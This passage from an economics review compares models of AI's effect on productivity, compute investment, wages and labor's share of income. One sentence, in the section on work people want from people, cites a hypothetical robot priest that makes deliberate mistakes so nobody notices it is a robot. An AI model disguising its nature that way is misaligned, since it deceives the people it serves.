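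*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), an update covering 65 US industries, raises the upper end to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. According to a policy brief from SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum, AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where exposed industries are smaller and adoption is slower.

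Methods that do not count tasks also give figures well above Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel get 0.8 percentage points a year if AI matches the computer boom of the late 1990s and 1.3 if it matches electrification in 1920s Europe. In the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel reports up to 1 point a year for US labor productivity, using a method based on investment in software, data and other intangible assets. The historical comparisons assume that AI will be as important as those earlier technologies, which the task-based method is partly meant to test.

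### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply Hulten's theorem in their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. They multiply the labor share of 60 percent by the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of that work actually done with AI, and the gain from using it. They measure the gain in logarithms, so 0.30 means a 26 percent cost reduction and 0.80 means 55 percent. The TFP column below shows the results.

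| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | Share done with AI | Log gain | TFP | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | +0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | +3.2% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | +14% | +32% |

The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and gives almost the same TFP gain, but by 2030 instead of the mid-2030s. Each input in the extreme scenario is at most about three times as large as in the modest one, but because the inputs are multiplied together, the TFP gain is 20 times as large.

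GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automated work needs additional capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They reason that investors around the world can finance data centers, which take only a year or two to build. If capital grew less, GDP would rise less, and wages could fall below what they would be without AI.

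Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median answers imply a GDP gain of about 8 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, though they are better evidence of public expectations than of economic growth.

### Acemoglu's inputs after two years of data

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) cites survey results in which workers report saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours with generative AI. If they used all of that time to produce more, TFP would already be about 0.8 to 1.3 percent higher, more than Acemoglu expects for the whole decade. But workers may misjudge how much time they save, and they may not spend that time on more work.

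The starting values that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply a smaller effect. They assume that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, that people use it for 10 percent of that work, and that the log gain is between 0.30 and 0.45. These values would make TFP roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent higher than without AI. Even the low end, reached about two years after Acemoglu's first draft, is more than a third of his ten-year total. Neither figure would be easy to confirm in national statistics, because TFP normally grows by about 1 percent a year.

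The 23 percent is now the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs if it is read as an estimate of what is profitable. AI has become much cheaper since 2024, and Merali treats the cost of running it as negligible beside professional wages. The figure may still be reasonable as an estimate of how much firms will use AI. Only 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, though they employed 32 percent of workers, and most of these firms used it for few tasks.

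The 20 percent exposure figure now looks like a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues use 14 percent for mid-2026, but that figure is based on data on Claude alone, with assistance counted at half weight and tasks where use is rare left out. Their assumptions for 2030 range from 20 to 50 percent, and they expect that AI will eventually be able to do all cognitive work, which is about 62 percent of employment.

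The 27 percent labor cost saving is still close to the results of field trials, which Korinek and colleagues summarize as a reduction of about 26 to 36 percent. Merali's 81 percent productivity gain corresponds to a saving of about 45 percent, but the tasks took less than an hour.

The discount for hard tasks remains the least certain input. On tasks that required several steps and outside tools, Merali found a much smaller gain that could not be distinguished from zero. But participants had only a text chatbot with limited tool access, so the experiment probably understates what current AI agents can do on such tasks.

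## Where the assumptions about compute, bottlenecks and human labor differ

Acemoglu's estimate depends on how much of today's work AI can do cheaply within ten years. The long-run models assume that machines eventually do nearly all of it, but their results still differ because they make different assumptions about the supply of compute, other inputs that could run short, and work that people want from other people. Thompson and colleagues question Restrepo's chapter on all these points.

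### Buying compute with output

In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a rate that nothing else in the economy affects. Thompson and colleagues object that this hides important parts of the transition and ask for models in which the economy has to produce its compute. Korinek's models already do this for machines in general, which households build by saving part of output.

Whether growth can explode depends on this choice. Take Restrepo's economy after machines have also taken over science, when output is roughly proportional to knowledge times compute. Suppose it spends a constant share of output on new compute, at a constant cost per unit. Then

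growth rate of compute = c × knowledge

where c reflects the share invested and the cost. Restrepo holds the growth rate on the left constant. Here it doubles whenever knowledge doubles, and the extra compute produces more knowledge.

Suppose compute grows by 10 percent a year at first and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 1. If the growth rates of knowledge and compute start at a ratio that stays constant, knowledge grows half as fast as compute. The growth rate of compute reaches 20 percent after 10 years and 40 percent after 15, and in the equations output becomes infinite in year 20. With β at 3, this happens in year 40. The dates mean little, but no value of β prevents the explosion. Restrepo is right that output explodes only if compute does, but in this version compute does explode.

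Having to buy compute can also slow growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that if the cost of doing a task with AI falls slowly, extra compute may not be worth buying, and the stock of compute could stop growing. They show that the yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. AI chips have done much better. Their performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a data page from the research group Epoch AI, though most of the gain came with a single generation of chips.

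The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but none are statistically significant. Performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold. Spending cannot grow that fast for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research, puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. If that investment kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would equal all of today's GDP in about eight years. Either output starts to grow much faster or the growth of compute slows, and a model with a fixed growth rate for compute leaves out both possibilities.

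Operations per second may also be a poor measure of what chips can do, because memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Cheaper answers and costly automation

Better algorithms can make up for slower chips by reducing the compute a task needs. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware.

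Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computing, so most of the decline probably comes from using less compute per answer. The rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and nearly 25-fold on another.

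These figures weaken one of the discussants' arguments for a slow transition. Thompson and colleagues cite Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, a task that costs 1,000 times too much to automate becomes affordable after ten years. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, this takes less than three years. But Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of answering test questions. The cost of fitting a system into a particular workplace is separate and may fall much more slowly.

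### Who earns the return on compute

Restrepo concludes that nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. His model has no other kind of capital, so any income not paid to workers goes to those owners. Korinek and Suh extend their model to treat compute as one of many kinds of capital. In this extension, a burst of progress makes many tasks automatable before the compute for them exists.

At first, a unit of compute replaces a worker and earns as much as a worker, well above the return on other capital. All new investment therefore goes into compute, and wages fall as compute accumulates. Once compute has replaced everyone in the newly automated tasks, its return drops sharply, while wages and the return on other capital rise. Eventually compute earns the same return as other capital, though Korinek and Suh say the adjustment could take a long time.

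This process appears to be in its early stages. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Labor's share of income can fall to zero in both accounts, but they differ on what replaces it. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource like land. Land earns a lasting rent because nobody can make more of it. If investors can keep building compute, its extra return disappears, and distributing compute means distributing the income from capital in general.

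### What makes work supplementary

The usual production function in economics, with a constant elasticity of substitution, leaves no room for Restrepo's supplementary work, whose value has to level off as output grows. In that function,

value of one more unit of a task ∝ (output ÷ quantity of the task)^(1/elasticity)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, output cannot keep growing while the amount of one task stays fixed. If it is one, the value of the fixed task rises in proportion to output. If it is 4, tasks substitute for each other easily, but a 10,000-fold increase in output still makes the fixed task ten times as valuable. Further growth keeps raising its value.

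Supplementary work needs a function in which the value levels off. Suppose m is the amount of a task that machines do, h is the amount of a task that people do, and

output = m + m × h ÷ (m + h)

With h fixed at 1, another unit of the human task is worth 0.25 when m is 1, 0.81 when m is 9 and 0.98 when m is 99. It never exceeds 1, however large the economy becomes. Economists can't easily learn from data whether real jobs behave this way, because the condition concerns output far beyond any they have observed.

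In Thompson and colleagues' example, where the value of every task levels off, output can grow forever by expanding any one task. They conclude that Restrepo's definition of AGI is stricter than necessary. Unlimited growth only requires machines to master some set of tasks sufficient for it, even if they never replace athletes.

### Minerals, land and energy

Even if machines can do all the work, Restrepo's wage guarantee fails if production is limited by something people cannot readily make by working more. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which may run short. The combined total of wages and returns to scarce factors would still rise, and Restrepo takes comfort in this because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But someone who lives on wages and owns none of these factors could still lose.

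Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which minerals in fixed supply earn 10 percent of income and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, whereas they would rise forever at this pace of automation if production didn't need the minerals. After 25 years labor has lost its scarcity premium, even though some tasks still require people. Each added machine leaves fewer minerals per machine, so the return on saving falls until households stop adding capital. With their parameters, the wage ends at 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 after full automation in an economy that doesn't need the minerals.

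Growth stops in this simulation partly because technology, apart from automation, does not improve. When Trammell and Korinek let it improve, long-run growth after full automation equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resource share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year with a resource share of 5 percent, and by 10 percent with a share of 10 percent. Today the same improvement produces growth of about 1.5 percent a year, because capital earns only a third of income.

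They consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and this share is not rising appreciably. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the earth, and rare earths are widespread in low concentrations, so extracting more of them mostly requires energy. Data-center construction has not yet run into such a limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

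A small resource share harms wages much more than growth. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines and people are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate even when technology improves both equally, and fall when it improves only machines. If the two are imperfect substitutes and only machines improve, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between them is below 20 for a resource share of 5 percent, or below 10 for a share of 10 percent. Their argument against a resource limit is therefore a good reason to expect growth, but a weaker reason to expect high wages.

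### How far research still needs people

In Restrepo's model, automating science leads to the higher growth rate only if machines take over every scientific bottleneck. Thompson and colleagues suspect that some abilities improve so little with extra compute that AGI could be delayed for a long time. They support this with benchmark scores from August 2025, which are too old to describe current models. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

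Models with high scores are still not full replacements for researchers, though. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models that lead its index. The tasks come from one small organization, but much of its work is AI research, so the result is directly relevant to whether models can replace researchers.

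The number of artificial researchers is unlikely to be the main limit. A report in Epoch AI's research list estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, far more than the roughly 10 million human researchers. Coordination could be a limit even if each agent were as good as a person. Trammell argues in a July 2026 report on the same list that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Restrepo's extension has no such limit, because in it doubling all scientific work doubles the rate of progress at a given level of knowledge.

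### Work that people want from people

In Restrepo's equation, compute can replace a person in any task at some finite rate. Some of this replacement is already happening. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed adults, published in August 2026, one in five US workers said AI does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

The equation fits badly where customers care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues argue that human struggle and achievement are essential to sport's value, and it is hard to see how more compute could supply them. Restrepo's example of a superhuman therapist shows that a machine might provide better therapy, which is enough if the patient wants to get well. It does not answer the objection if the patient wants to talk to a person. He suggests that live performances and entertainment may not be essential for growth and that humans may keep doing this work,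 in which case its value levels off in his model.

Wages for a type of work can rise without limit only if machines cannot replace people in it and its value keeps rising as the economy grows. If compute can do the work, the cost of that compute caps the wage, and if the work's value levels off, so does the wage.

Thompson and colleagues give one reason why some of this work could become more valuable. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward things like healthcare, entertainment and education. Restrepo's model rules out this shift because its constant returns apply to tastes as well as production. The shift would help workers only if people still wanted humans to provide these services.

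Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs." Because tasks are gross complements in their model, enough reserved work can keep labor scarce and wages growing after full automation has become possible. With their parameters, long-run wage growth is highest when machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In a simulation where AGI would otherwise arrive after 20 years, a government trying to maximize that growth starts to hold automation back after year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced.

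Reservations about AI judges and priests may not last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people would be hard to justify. Korinek and Suh also imagine a robot priest that occasionally makes deliberate mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot. AI images are already hard to recognize. Epoch AI found that US adults identify those from recent models only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with about 71 percent for early Midjourney models.

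Trammell and Korinek are less sure that demand for human services will disappear. Motor vehicles replaced horses in most of their uses, yet total spending on horses has not approached zero. Some demand could likewise remain for humans in childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI, but theory cannot predict what this work will pay.

### Why one model promises gains and the other a collapse

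Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as before, while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. The two results are compatible because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, whereas Korinek and Suh start their simulations when machines already do about 61 percent of tasks.

The table shows Korinek and Suh's simulated wages alongside those from the earlier two-task example of Restrepo's model. The units differ between rows, so wages can be compared only within a row.

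| Model | Wage with no automation | Wage with partial automation | Wage with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | about 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Restrepo, two-task example with plentiful compute | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same at zero and at full automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds there too, just barely. When the wage collapses, workers lose the scarcity premium they earned while machines could do only part of the work. The wage in the two-task example falls for the same reason when someone discovers how to automate task 2.

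In the second row, workers end up better off than they would be without machines because the tasks need different amounts of compute, and people can specialize in the one where their work saves the most compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, one unit of capital replaces one unit of labor in every automated task, so workers gain nothing by specializing.

The middle column is the relevant starting point for people working now, which is why Thompson and colleagues doubt that full automation would benefit workers. They cite David Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's results allow for such losses, and his guarantee does not establish how much of today's pay is a scarcity premium.

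The guarantee also assumes that workers receive their marginal product. Thompson and colleagues warn that owners of AI systems could become so much richer than everyone else that they gain overwhelming political power and change how income is distributed. Workers might then earn less than the value of the compute they save and need transfers to maintain their standard of living.
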